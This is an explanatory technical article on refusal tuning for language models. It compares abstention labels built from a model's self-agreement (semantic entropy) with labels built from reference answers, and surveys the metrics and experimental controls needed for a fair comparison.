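# Teaching language models to say "I don't know": labels from self-agreement compared with labels from reference answers

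## What are the two kinds of label, and how does each build the training data?

Refusal tuning fine-tunes a language model to answer some questions and to say "I don't know" to others. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples. The aim is to reduce hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false text. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers doesn't prevent hallucination and may encourage it, because every example ends in an answer, even when the model never learned the fact in its original training. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) traces hallucination to this gap between the training answers and what the model knows, which teaches the model to guess.

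The remedy needs training examples that end in a refusal (usually called an abstention), and there are two broad ways to choose the questions for them. A gold-answer label comes from checking the model's answer against a reference answer, the trusted answer that a dataset stores with the question. A reference-free label comes from the model's behavior alone, usually its self-agreement, which can be measured by asking it the same question ten times and checking whether the answers mean the same thing. Reference answers are expensive, and for many subjects nobody has collected them. If self-agreement labels worked equally well, anyone with a list of questions could do refusal tuning. But a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times, so experiments are needed to measure how often that happens and whether the savings justify it.

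### The recipe

All versions of refusal tuning share one procedure. It starts with a base model and a set of questions. A labeling rule marks each question "answer" or "abstain". Each question then gets a target text, the text that the model should produce in response: some form of "I don't know" on an "abstain" question, an answer on an "answer" question. The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make each target more probable given its question. For a question $q$ with target tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), training minimizes

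$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

summed over the whole set, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token.

Zhang and colleagues report a typical result from asking two models where Blaine Willenborg was born. The model fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered "New York", but the reference answer is Miami. The refusal-tuned model said the birthplace is not known.

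The label affects training only by determining the target text, so a wrong label trains the model on the wrong response.

Labels are also specific to one model, because models differ in which questions they get right. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared training Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model, on labels from its own answers with training it on labels from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. With its own labels, the model either answered correctly or refused a question marked as unknown on about 75% of test questions. The figure was 69% with Mistral's labels and 62% with Baichuan's. Part of the drop probably occurred because the other models' labels contained many refusals, which made the model refuse many questions it could have answered. For both kinds of label, whoever does the labeling has to run the model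 on every training question first, and the two kinds differ in how the answers are then used.

### Labels from reference answers

In R-Tuning, the standard gold-answer recipe, Zhang and colleagues run the model once over the training questions and compare each prediction with the reference answer. They put a question in the "certain" set if the two match and in the "uncertain" set if they don't. For open questions, a prediction matches if the reference answer appears among the first few tokens of the output. For multiple-choice questions, the prediction is the option to which the model gives the highest probability.

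They build training data from the two sets in one of two ways. In their main version, which they call padding, every question keeps its reference answer as the target. They then append a fixed question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", according to the label. The model learns to answer every question and then say whether it is sure. In the other version, replacement, they replace the reference answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 expressions of ignorance. Replacement is closer to what most people would mean by refusing, but it discards reference answers that padding uses.

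A single answer is not enough to label a question reliably, though. A model may get a question right in six attempts out of ten, and one correct attempt cannot distinguish that question from one it always gets right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the ideal measure as the model's expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. Nobody can collect all of them, so in practice researchers draw $k$ samples and take the share that are correct.

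Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, and Cheng and colleagues both build their labels on this estimate. Both groups draw ten samples per question and mark it "answer" when the share of right answers reaches a threshold. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so one right answer is enough, while Cheng and colleagues set it at 1.0, so all ten must be right. Under the stricter threshold, 55% of Cheng and colleagues' test questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, counted as unknown to Llama-2-7b-chat. Both groups also varied the threshold and found that a higher one produces a more cautious model. The term "gold-answer label" therefore covers quite different policies, and a comparison with reference-free labels may depend on which one the experimenters chose.

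One variant, which Yang and colleagues call Multisample, uses no threshold. They turn each of the ten samples into a separate training example, keeping the right answers and replacing each wrong one with a refusal. If six of a question's samples are right, the question appears in the training set six times with an answer and four times with "I don't know".

Labels from reference answers can still be wrong, because a response can be matched to the reference incorrectly. The usual check is to search the response for the reference string. According to figures cited by Cheng and colleagues, this agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The references also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found a TriviaQA item whose reference answer is that Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. Their model answered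 "False", which a gold-answer rule counts as wrong, although they found no conclusive evidence either way.

### Labels from self-agreement

The main reference-free method, which later work calls SE-Tuning, comes from *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024). It uses semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to measure how uncertain a model is about what to answer, as opposed to how to phrase it. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups.

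In SE-Tuning, the model first gives one standard answer to each training question at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at 0.1 the model nearly always produces its most probable answer. It then gives ten more answers at a temperature of 1.0, so that they vary. A second model sorts these ten by meaning, grouping two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. The question is included because "Paris" on its own does not imply "The capital of France is Paris", although the two are equivalent as answers to "What is the capital of France?" Tjandra and colleagues tried two models as judges of entailment, the small specialist DeBERTa and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the sorting takes 45 comparisons in each direction.

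Say that the $M$ answers fall into groups $C_1, \dots, C_m$. The discrete semantic entropy of the question is

$$SE(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|C_i|}{M} \ln \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in a group. It is 0 when all the answers share one meaning. With ten samples it cannot exceed $\ln 10$, about 2.30, which it reaches when no two answers agree. (The original definition weights each group by the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in it. The discrete version only counts answers, so the text of the samples is all it needs.) If the entropy exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the question gets the mark "abstain", and otherwise "answer".

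Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 in equal steps. With ten samples, a threshold of 0.25 gives the label "answer" only when all ten agree, because a nine-to-one split already has an entropy of 0.33. A threshold of 2.25 gives the label "abstain" only when no two samples agree, because a single matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter, which is not quite the same as how large the majority is. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and at least five of them must be wrong. Six identical answers plus four that match no others have a higher entropy, 1.23, although the six may all be right.

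R-Tuning-U, an older reference-free rule that Zhang and colleagues present as a variant of their own method, does not sort answers by meaning. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and apply the same entropy formula directly to the answer strings. "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as different answers, and ten different paraphrases of one correct sentence have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum. This hardly matters for answers of a word or two, but with full sentences, string entropy can reflect phrasing more than doubt. Zhang and colleagues then rank the questions by entropy and mark the most uncertain half "unsure" instead of using a fixed threshold, so half of the training data is refusals regardless of how much the model knows.

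String entropy and semantic entropy both measure self-agreement by comparing several answers to one question. The probability of a single answer also requires no reference answer, but it does not measure self-agreement. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens, so it is available after one pass and takes far less computation than generating and sorting ten samples. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains models to abstain using token-probability confidence and finds the result competitive with training on gold-answer labels. The raw product depends on wording as well as meaning, because a fact with many natural phrasings has its probability spread over all of them. The paper gives confidently wrong facts as the method's main limitation, and semantic entropy has the same one.

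Semantic entropy can also go wrong in the sorting step. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings with those of a human rater. Two-way entailment scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. If the judge splits one meaning into two groups, the entropy rises and an answerable question may be labeled for refusal. If it merges two meanings, the entropy falls and a question that should be refused may be labeled as answerable.

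### Four questions under both rules

An invented example shows where the two kinds of label differ. A model answers each of four questions once at low temperature, then gives ten sampled answers to each. The gold-answer label here follows R-Tuning and depends only on the first answer. The reference-free label uses semantic entropy with a threshold of 1.0.

| Question | Ten samples | First answer | Semantic entropy | Gold-answer label | Reference-free label |
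| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris ×10 | Paris (right) | 0 | answer | answer |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney ×10 | Sydney (wrong) | 0 | abstain | answer |
| Who wrote *The Good Soldier*? | Ford Madox Ford ×6, four other novelists once each | Ford Madox Ford (right) | 1.23 | answer | abstain |
| When did Greenland leave the European Economic Community? | 1982 ×3, 1984 ×3, 1985 ×2, 1986 ×2 | 1982 (wrong; it was 1985) | 1.37 | abstain | abstain |

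For the novel, the entropy is $-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 4 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23$. For Greenland, it is $-2 \times 0.3 \ln 0.3 - 2 \times 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.722 + 0.644 = 1.366$, which rounds to 1.37.

The rules give the same mark on France and Greenland. They differ on Australia, where the model makes a self-consistent error, giving a wrong answer with the same meaning every time. They also differ on the novel, where the model gives an unstable correct answer, in which the first answer is right but the other samples disagree.

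The disagreement about the novel is shallower than the one about Greenland because it depends on where the thresholds are set. If the entropy threshold rose from 1.0 to 1.25, the novel would become a question to answer, while Greenland would stay a refusal. If the entropy threshold stayed the same but the gold-answer rule used the strict standard of Cheng and colleagues, six right answers in ten would not be enough, and both rules would label the novel "abstain". Refusing might not even be a mistake here, since a user who sampled this model at a temperature of 1.0 would get the wrong novelist four times in ten. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) make the related objection that entropy reduces all the samples to one score per question. They instead judge each answer by the size of its own group, with a threshold of five out of ten, which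 "Ford Madox Ford" passes.

Sydney's entropy is 0, the same as Paris's, so no threshold can separate the two, and neither can changing the group size. Every version of the gold-answer rule, from the most lenient to the strictest, marks the Sydney question "abstain". Yang and colleagues distinguish a model that makes something up from one that faithfully repeats something false it has learned. The second problem seems to them impossible to address without outside knowledge or a direct edit to the model. They also suppose that a wrong answer on general trivia is more likely to be made up than to be a learned falsehood, and reference-free labeling in effect depends on that assumption.

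The lenient gold-answer rule of Yang and colleagues also gives an odd result on the Greenland question. Two of the ten samples gave the correct year, 1985, which is enough for the label "answer" at a threshold of 0.1, so its label would differ from both labels in the table.

### Three places where reference answers enter

A method can use reference answers to assign the labels, to set the answer target, and to choose the threshold. It may use them for some of these steps and not others.

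| Method | What sets the label | Answer target | What sets the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning (padding) | reference answer, one prediction | reference answer | no threshold |
| Yang and colleagues | reference answer, ten samples | the model's own answer, confirmed as correct | fixed at 0.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | reference answer, ten samples | the model's own answer, confirmed as correct | fixed at 1.0 |
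| R-Tuning-U | agreement of answer strings | reference answer | the most uncertain half |
| SE-Tuning | agreement of meanings | the model's own answer, unchecked | score on questions with reference answers |

The effect of a wrong label depends on which answer is used as the training target. Both reference-free methods would probably mark the Australian question for answering. SE-Tuning uses the model's standard answer as the target, so the model is trained to say "Sydney". R-Tuning-U uses the reference answer, so the model is trained to say "Canberra", followed by "I am sure". The label is wrong in both cases, but SE-Tuning reinforces the error, while R-Tuning-U may correct it. Zhang and colleagues list as an advantage of R-Tuning-U that it needs no reference answers for the uncertain questions. That would be true with replacement targets, but in the padded form they describe, the target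 includes the reference answer for both certain and uncertain questions.

Training on correct answers can also do harm. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 questions as their refusal-tuned ones, but with reference answers in place of the refusals. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, the comparison model got 87.7% right, against 95.9% for the version that had learned to refuse by the 0.1 rule. Their explanation is that training a model to give answers it does not know teaches it to make things up. This is a reason to prefer the model's own words as the target, as both Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues do. However, both groups first use a reference answer to confirm that those words are correct, whereas SE-Tuning does not check whether they are.

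Labels from self-agreement can still depend on reference answers through the choice of threshold. To choose one for SE-Tuning, Tjandra and colleagues train a model at each of nine values and keep the value that scores best on held-out questions, 500 per dataset. The score counts right and wrong answers, so computing it requires reference answers, a quarter as many as labeling their 2,000 training questions would. Selecting the training questions can create a similar dependence. Yang and colleagues draw theirs from a pool with equal numbers that the model gets right and wrong, and they need reference answers to build it. The equal split influences the share of refusals much as a threshold does.

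Neither R-Tuning-U nor SE-Tuning, as originally run, is reference-free at all three points. A combination that was would use semantic entropy for the label, the model's own answer as the target, and a fixed share of refusals instead of a tuned threshold. However, someone would have to guess the right share, with no way to check the guess.

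## What must a fair comparison hold fixed, and how is the outcome scored?

The share of refusals in the training data also affects how truthful a model looks after training. The obvious score for refusal tuning is the hallucination rate, but a model can lower that rate by answering fewer questions, as long as the ones it still answers are easy. It can do this without getting any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

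In an invented example, a base model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. Two refusal-tuned versions give the same answer as the base model whenever they answer, so they differ only in which questions they refuse. One answers 300 questions and the other answers 700.

| | Low-coverage model | High-coverage model | High-coverage model, 300 most confident answers | High-coverage model, 300 answers at random |
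| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 270 | 490 | 285 | 210 |
| Wrong | 30 | 210 | 15 | 90 |
| Abstentions | 700 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong, as a share of answered questions | 10% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 3% | 21% | 1.5% | 9% |

At matched coverage, with only its 300 most confident answers kept, the high-coverage model makes half as many errors as the low-coverage model. When all answers are counted, the low-coverage model looks far more truthful by either measure, but the high-coverage model attempted 400 more questions, and those were mostly harder.

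The last column shows what happens if the high-coverage model withholds 400 answers at random. Wrong answers fall from 21% to 9% of all questions, even though the refusals don't depend on whether the answers are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give this as a reason not to trust a hallucination rate computed over all questions. If the rate is computed over answered questions instead, random refusal no longer lowers it, but answering only easy questions still does.

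Both denominators have legitimate uses. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the two quantities selective risk and generalized risk. If a model answers a set $A$ of $N$ questions, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i, \qquad \text{generalized risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

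Selective risk is the hallucination rate as defined here, and users can use it to judge how far to trust an answer the model has given. Operators can use generalized risk to estimate how many false answers to expect per thousand questions. Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage, so at matched coverage the two measures always rank methods in the same order.

### What each score rewards

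Any single score has to put a value on an abstention. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, the share of all questions answered correctly counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the share answered wrongly counts it the same as a right one. Right answers minus wrong answers puts it halfway between. Each of these values favors a different coverage.

For R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on answered questions, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. This metric leaves out abstentions, so a model can raise its score by answering only the questions it is surest of, and can get a perfect score even if it answers only ten questions out of thousands.

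Average precision (AP), their other score, requires an answer to every question and a confidence for each. It ranks the $n$ answers from most to least confident. Let $P(k)$ be the share of right answers among the top $k$, and $R(k)$ the share of all the model's right answers that fall in the top $k$. Then, with $R(0) = 0$,

$$AP = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(R(k) - R(k-1)\bigr)\,P(k)$$

which is the average of $P(k)$ over the positions where a right answer stands. AP rewards putting right answers ahead of wrong ones. It has no cutoff, so it avoids the coverage problem, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the model refuses the right questions in use. It isn't a pure measure of ranking either. Under a random order it comes out near the model's overall accuracy, so a model that knows more starts higher. And in R-Tuning the confidence combines the probability of "I am sure" with the probability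 of the answer itself, so a good AP may owe something to ordinary token probabilities as well as to the learned expression of doubt.

The risk-coverage curve uses the same ranking. It plots selective risk against coverage as the model goes from answering only its most confident question to answering all of them. The area under it, AURC, is the average height:

$$AURC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - P(k)\bigr)$$

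Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives it a plain reading: the risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage at random, with every level equally likely. AURC rewards both knowing more and ranking well. Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to errors at high confidence, and they propose averaging generalized risk instead (AUGRC). A fourth score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Four answers, one of them wrong, are enough to show how these scores differ:

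| Rank of the wrong answer | AP | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st (most confident) | 0.639 | 0 | 0.521 | 0.250 |
| 2nd | 0.806 | 0.333 | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| 3rd | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 4th (least confident) | 1 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Moving the error from first place to second improves AURC by 0.25, but moving it from third to fourth improves it by only 0.083. AUGRC changes by the same amount at each step. Traub and colleagues found that using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The choice of metric probably matters here too, because a self-consistent error tends to come with high confidence, where AURC weighs errors most.

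A model that has learned to print "I don't know" has one coverage and one risk, so it appears on the plot as a single point rather than a curve. The usual solution is to adjust the other method until its coverage is the same and then compare the two risks.

Tjandra and colleagues designed the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) to combine accuracy and coverage in one number. For a model that gives $C$ right and $I$ wrong answers on a dataset of $|D|$ questions,

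$$AED = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (|D| - C)^2}{2\,|D|^2}}$$

The AED is the distance from a perfect model, scaled so that answering everything correctly gives 0 and answering everything wrongly gives 1. (The paper says that a perfect model maximizes the AED, but by the formula it minimizes it.) In the paper's example, two models are given 2,500 questions, and each is right on 70% of those it answers. The model that answers all 2,500 has an AED of 0.30, while the model that answers only ten has an AED of 0.71, almost the same as if it had refused every question.

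So the AED penalizes refusals heavily. In the 1,000-question example, the high-coverage model has a better AED than the low-coverage model (0.39 against 0.52), although its hallucination rate is three times as high. For the low-coverage model, one more answer improves the expected squared AED if it has more than about a 4% chance of being right. For the high-coverage model, this threshold is about 29%, and it can never exceed 50%. A better AED therefore doesn't prove that a model hallucinates less. That may be acceptable for trivia, but a medical service is unlikely to want a model to guess at those odds.

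An and Xu use F1 scores, which depend on what the base model could do before tuning. They call a question known if the base model answered it correctly and unknown if it did not, and then count what the tuned model does:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unknown | no cell | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

The scores for answering, abstaining and both combined are

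$$F1_{ans} = \frac{2N_1}{2N_1 + 2N_2 + N_3 + N_4}, \qquad F1_{abs} = \frac{2N_5}{N_3 + N_4 + 2N_5}, \qquad F1_{rel} = \frac{2\,F1_{ans}\,F1_{abs}}{F1_{ans} + F1_{abs}}$$

$F1_{ans}$ rewards keeping the answers that the base model got right, and $F1_{abs}$ rewards refusing the questions it got wrong. Because $F1_{rel}$ is their harmonic mean, a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. The same counts give a direct measure of over-abstention, $N_3/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$.

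Definitions vary between papers even under one name. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, computes the recall of abstentions as $N_5/(N_2+N_4+N_5)$, which treats a wrong answer to a known question as a missed refusal. An and Xu leave $N_2$ out. The survey lists more than a dozen metrics and concludes that no single one captures every aspect of performance. On the two invented models the scores disagree about the winner:

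| Score | Low-coverage model | High-coverage model | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90% | 70% | low coverage |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 27% | 49% | high coverage |
| Right minus wrong, share of all questions | 24% | 28% | high coverage |
| AED (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.39 | high coverage |
| $F1_{ans}$ | 0.68 | 0.82 | high coverage |
| $F1_{abs}$ | 0.78 | 0.73 | low coverage |
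| $F1_{rel}$ | 0.73 | 0.77 | high coverage |

### A score that shares its criterion with the labels

The F1 scores have a problem that the other scores do not. An and Xu count a test question as known under the same condition that R-Tuning uses to label a training question "answer". Gold-answer tuning therefore trains a model to predict the same category that the F1 scores measure.

Suppose a test set holds 500 known and 500 unknown questions, and self-agreement labels differ from gold-answer labels on 100 of them: 50 unstable correct answers and 50 self-consistent errors. A model that reproduced the gold-answer labels perfectly, and kept its right answers, would have an $F1_{rel}$ of 1. A model that reproduced the self-agreement labels just as perfectly would have $N_1 = N_5 = 450$ and $N_3 = N_4 = 50$, giving an $F1_{rel}$ of 0.90. This ten-point gap would come from the labels alone, not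 from any failure in training.

Part of that gap is fair, because a self-consistent error gives the user a false statement and any score should count it. The part that comes from unstable correct answers depends on the scoring rule. Under the strict rule of Cheng and colleagues, those 50 questions would count as unknown, and the ceiling for self-agreement labels would rise to 0.95. The advantage should be largest in-domain, where the test questions resemble the ones used to tune the model. On other subjects the model has to generalize, so a good fit to the training labels helps less.

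The table also has no cell for questions that the base model got wrong but the tuned model answers correctly, so the F1 scores cannot account for them. Such cases may arise particularly after training on reference answers. An and Xu acknowledge that their scores only work when the evaluator knows which questions the model could answer correctly before tuning. Hallucination rate, AURC and AED do not need that information, since they depend only on the answers that the tuned model gives.

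### What the two models must share

We can attribute a difference in scores to the labels only if both methods use the same questions, base model, answer targets, share of training questions marked "abstain", number of thresholds tried, labeled data for tuning, and judge of correctness.

The comparison must use the same base model because one that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right has a hallucination rate of 30% without refusing anything, the same as the high-coverage model above. The questions must match in difficulty for a similar reason. If a person or place appears in both the training and the test questions, a model trained on reference answers may have learned the fact itself, and its lower error rate would then be weak evidence about its refusals. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* prevents this leakage by splitting the questions so that training and test share no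 entities.

Answer targets can produce a false winner even at matched coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show why by splitting the risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{ans} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{dis}$$

Here $r_0$ is the base model's error rate with no refusals. $G_{ans}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{dis}$ is the share of refused questions that the base model had wrong. Only $G_{dis}$ measures the quality of the refusals. In the example, $G_{dis}$ is 67% for the low-coverage model and 69% for the high-coverage model cut to 300 answers, and that small difference accounts for the gap in risk between 10% and 5%. Suppose training on reference answers had corrected 20 of the low-coverage model's 30 errors. Its risk would fall to 3.3%, below the other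 model's 5%, even though it refused the same questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw this in real models when they compared a model trained with rewards to a simple cutoff on semantic entropy. Nearly all of the trained model's advantage came from better answers.

The share of training questions marked "abstain" affects coverage regardless of which questions are marked. If the base model gets 80% of the training questions right, R-Tuning marks 20% for refusal, while R-Tuning-U, with its fixed rule, marks 50%. The second model will probably refuse more, and its hallucination rate may fall even if its labels are worse. Refusals can also spread beyond the kinds of questions marked for refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) varied the number of refusal examples from 1% to 100% of a pool of 2,000. A special token limited the spread to trivia questions, but became less effective as the number of refusal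 examples about time-dependent questions grew. Equal shares in training do not guarantee equal coverage in testing, so an experimenter has to check both.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best result can inflate a method's score by chance. Suppose nine equally good models each answer 500 validation questions and get about half right. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the best of nine independent scores would on average be 3.3 points above the true accuracy. (The inflation is smaller when all nine answer the same questions, because their chance errors are correlated.) A fresh test set removes this inflation, but nine thresholds still give the experimenter nine levels of coverage to choose from, while a method with a single setting gives only one. A fair comparison should therefore vary the gold-answer rule as well, for instance by changing how many of ten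 samples must be right.

Labeled data used for tuning can also distort the result. If only the reference-free method gets a labeled validation set for choosing its threshold, part of its success may come from those labels, and the comparison then overstates what a method can achieve without reference answers. The gold-answer method could have used the same labels to set its own threshold or as more training data.

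The judge determines which answers count as wrong, and judges err in different directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared several language-model judges with human annotations of 300 outputs. The open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the humans on 91%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on about 92%. But gpt-oss-20b rejected 25 right answers and accepted one wrong one, while Gemini rejected one right answer and accepted 21 wrong answers or refusals. Such errors cancel out if they affect both methods equally, but they may favor one method. A model trained on reference answers tends to copy their wording, so a judge that searches for matching strings could favor it over a model that gives the same facts in its own words.

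Response length can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that many uncertainty measures depend on response length, as do many automatic tests of correctness. Under tests based on word overlap, answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty measures, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that overlap tests disagree substantially with one another and with model judges, enough that the choice of test can raise a chosen method's ranking. A model judge seems the better choice, preferably from a different family than the models under test. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* uses a Gemma model to judge Llama and Qwen models so that the judge never scores a model from its own family.

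## What did the first comparisons find?

The claim that labels made without reference answers match or beat labels made with them comes from two papers. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with a reference-free variant, R-Tuning-U, and reported that the variant "generally achieves a higher AP score". In a 2024 workshop paper, Tjandra and colleagues added SE-Tuning to the comparison and reported that it "matches or outperforms" the earlier methods. The average results support both claims. But Zhang and colleagues removed reference answers from only one part of the training data, and Tjandra and colleagues tuned their own method in a way they did not tune R-Tuning.

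### Same answers, different marks

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. ParaRel has short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took the training and in-domain test questions from the first half of each dataset's subjects, and the out-of-domain test questions from the second half. ParaRel supplied 5,575 training questions, 5,584 in-domain test questions and 13,974 out-of-domain test questions, while MMLU supplied 2,448, 2,439 and 9,155. The base models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For R-Tuning-U, they marked half of the questions "unsure", choosing those on which the model's answers varied most.

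The scores below are average precision (AP) in percent, where higher is better. For comparison, the last column shows ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers without "sure" or "unsure" marks. Its confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

| Test questions | Model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Difference | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel, in-domain | 3B | 93.23 | 93.33 | +0.10 | 92.89 |
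| | 7B | 93.64 | 94.39 | +0.75 | 93.32 |
| | 13B | 94.44 | 95.39 | +0.95 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 3B | 69.41 | 71.98 | +2.57 | 68.42 |
| | 7B | 74.61 | 76.44 | +1.83 | 78.08 |
| | 13B | 77.30 | 80.87 | +3.57 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 3B | 24.96 | 24.60 | −0.36 | 24.19 |
| | 7B | 59.05 | 64.69 | +5.64 | 58.16 |
| | 13B | 68.87 | 66.00 | −2.87 | 51.93 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 3B | 24.75 | 25.52 | +0.77 | 26.08 |
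| | 7B | 68.69 | 67.70 | −0.99 | 66.38 |
| | 13B | 77.41 | 72.66 | −4.75 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning-U is ahead in all six ParaRel comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. On MMLU it is ahead in only two of six and trails by 0.4 points on average. One of those two wins is with the 3B model and is weak evidence, because before tuning that model got only 21% of the in-domain questions and 25% of the out-of-domain ones right, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that is mostly guessing has almost no known answers to rank above its guesses, so its AP stays near 25 whichever labels it is trained on. Without the 3B model, R-Tuning-U wins one MMLU comparison of four, and with the 13B model the gold-answer labels lead by 2.9 and 4.8 points.

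The answer format may be part of the reason. On MMLU, two random guesses among the four options agree a quarter of the time, and a habit such as preferring option B can also produce agreement. A wrong guess on ParaRel can be any of many names or places, so agreement there is more informative. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with yes-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible.

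A side experiment in the R-Tuning paper partly supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answer each training question five times, then compared the entropy of its answers on the questions that the gold-answer rule had labeled "sure" and "unsure". On ParaRel, the average entropy was 0.43 to 0.48 for "sure" questions and 0.69 to 0.74 for "unsure" ones, depending on which base model's answers had determined the labels. On MMLU the ranges were closer together, at 0.24 to 0.35 and 0.39 to 0.46. So disagreement among samples tracks wrong answers better on ParaRel, at least for GPT-3.5-turbo. Within MMLU, however, the gap was widest when the 13B model's answers had determined the labels, and R-Tuning-U did worst with that model.

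Ordinary fine-tuning, without "sure" or "unsure" marks, already reaches an AP of 93 to 94 on in-domain ParaRel questions, so neither kind of mark can add much there. On out-of-domain questions, the ordinary 7B model scores higher than both marked versions. Outside in-domain ParaRel, marking helps a lot only with the 13B model, where the benefit exceeds the difference between the two kinds of mark in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues give one score per cell, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller differences would appear again in a second run.

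### What R-Tuning-U did without

R-Tuning-U kept the reference answer in every training example and did without it only when marking examples "sure" or "unsure". This strengthens the comparison of labels, because the questions, base models and answer targets are all the same, so a better answer target cannot explain R-Tuning-U's lead. But it is weak evidence that developers can do without reference answers. It shows only that developers who already have them may not need them for the marks, and for those developers, sampling ten answers takes more compute than comparing one prediction with the reference.

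Judging by the base models' accuracy on in-domain test questions, R-Tuning marked roughly 58% to 64% of the training questions "unsure" on ParaRel and 59% to 79% on MMLU, while R-Tuning-U always marked 50%. R-Tuning-U's largest win came with the 7B model on MMLU, even though nearly half of its "sure" marks there must have gone to questions the base model got wrong. The base model got only about 27% of the questions right, but R-Tuning-U marked half of them "sure".

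One possible explanation is that the marks describe the model before tuning, while the test measures it afterward. After R-Tuning-U, the 7B model got 42% of the in-domain MMLU questions right, so some "sure" marks that were wrong at first may have become right as the model learned from the reference answers. The 13B model hardly improved on the same questions (from 41.4% to 41.9%), and the gold-answer marks did better for that model. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, since the 7B model also improved a good deal out-of-domain, where R-Tuning still led slightly. Zhang and colleagues report no overall accuracy for R-Tuning on these questions, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from better answers and how much from better ranking.

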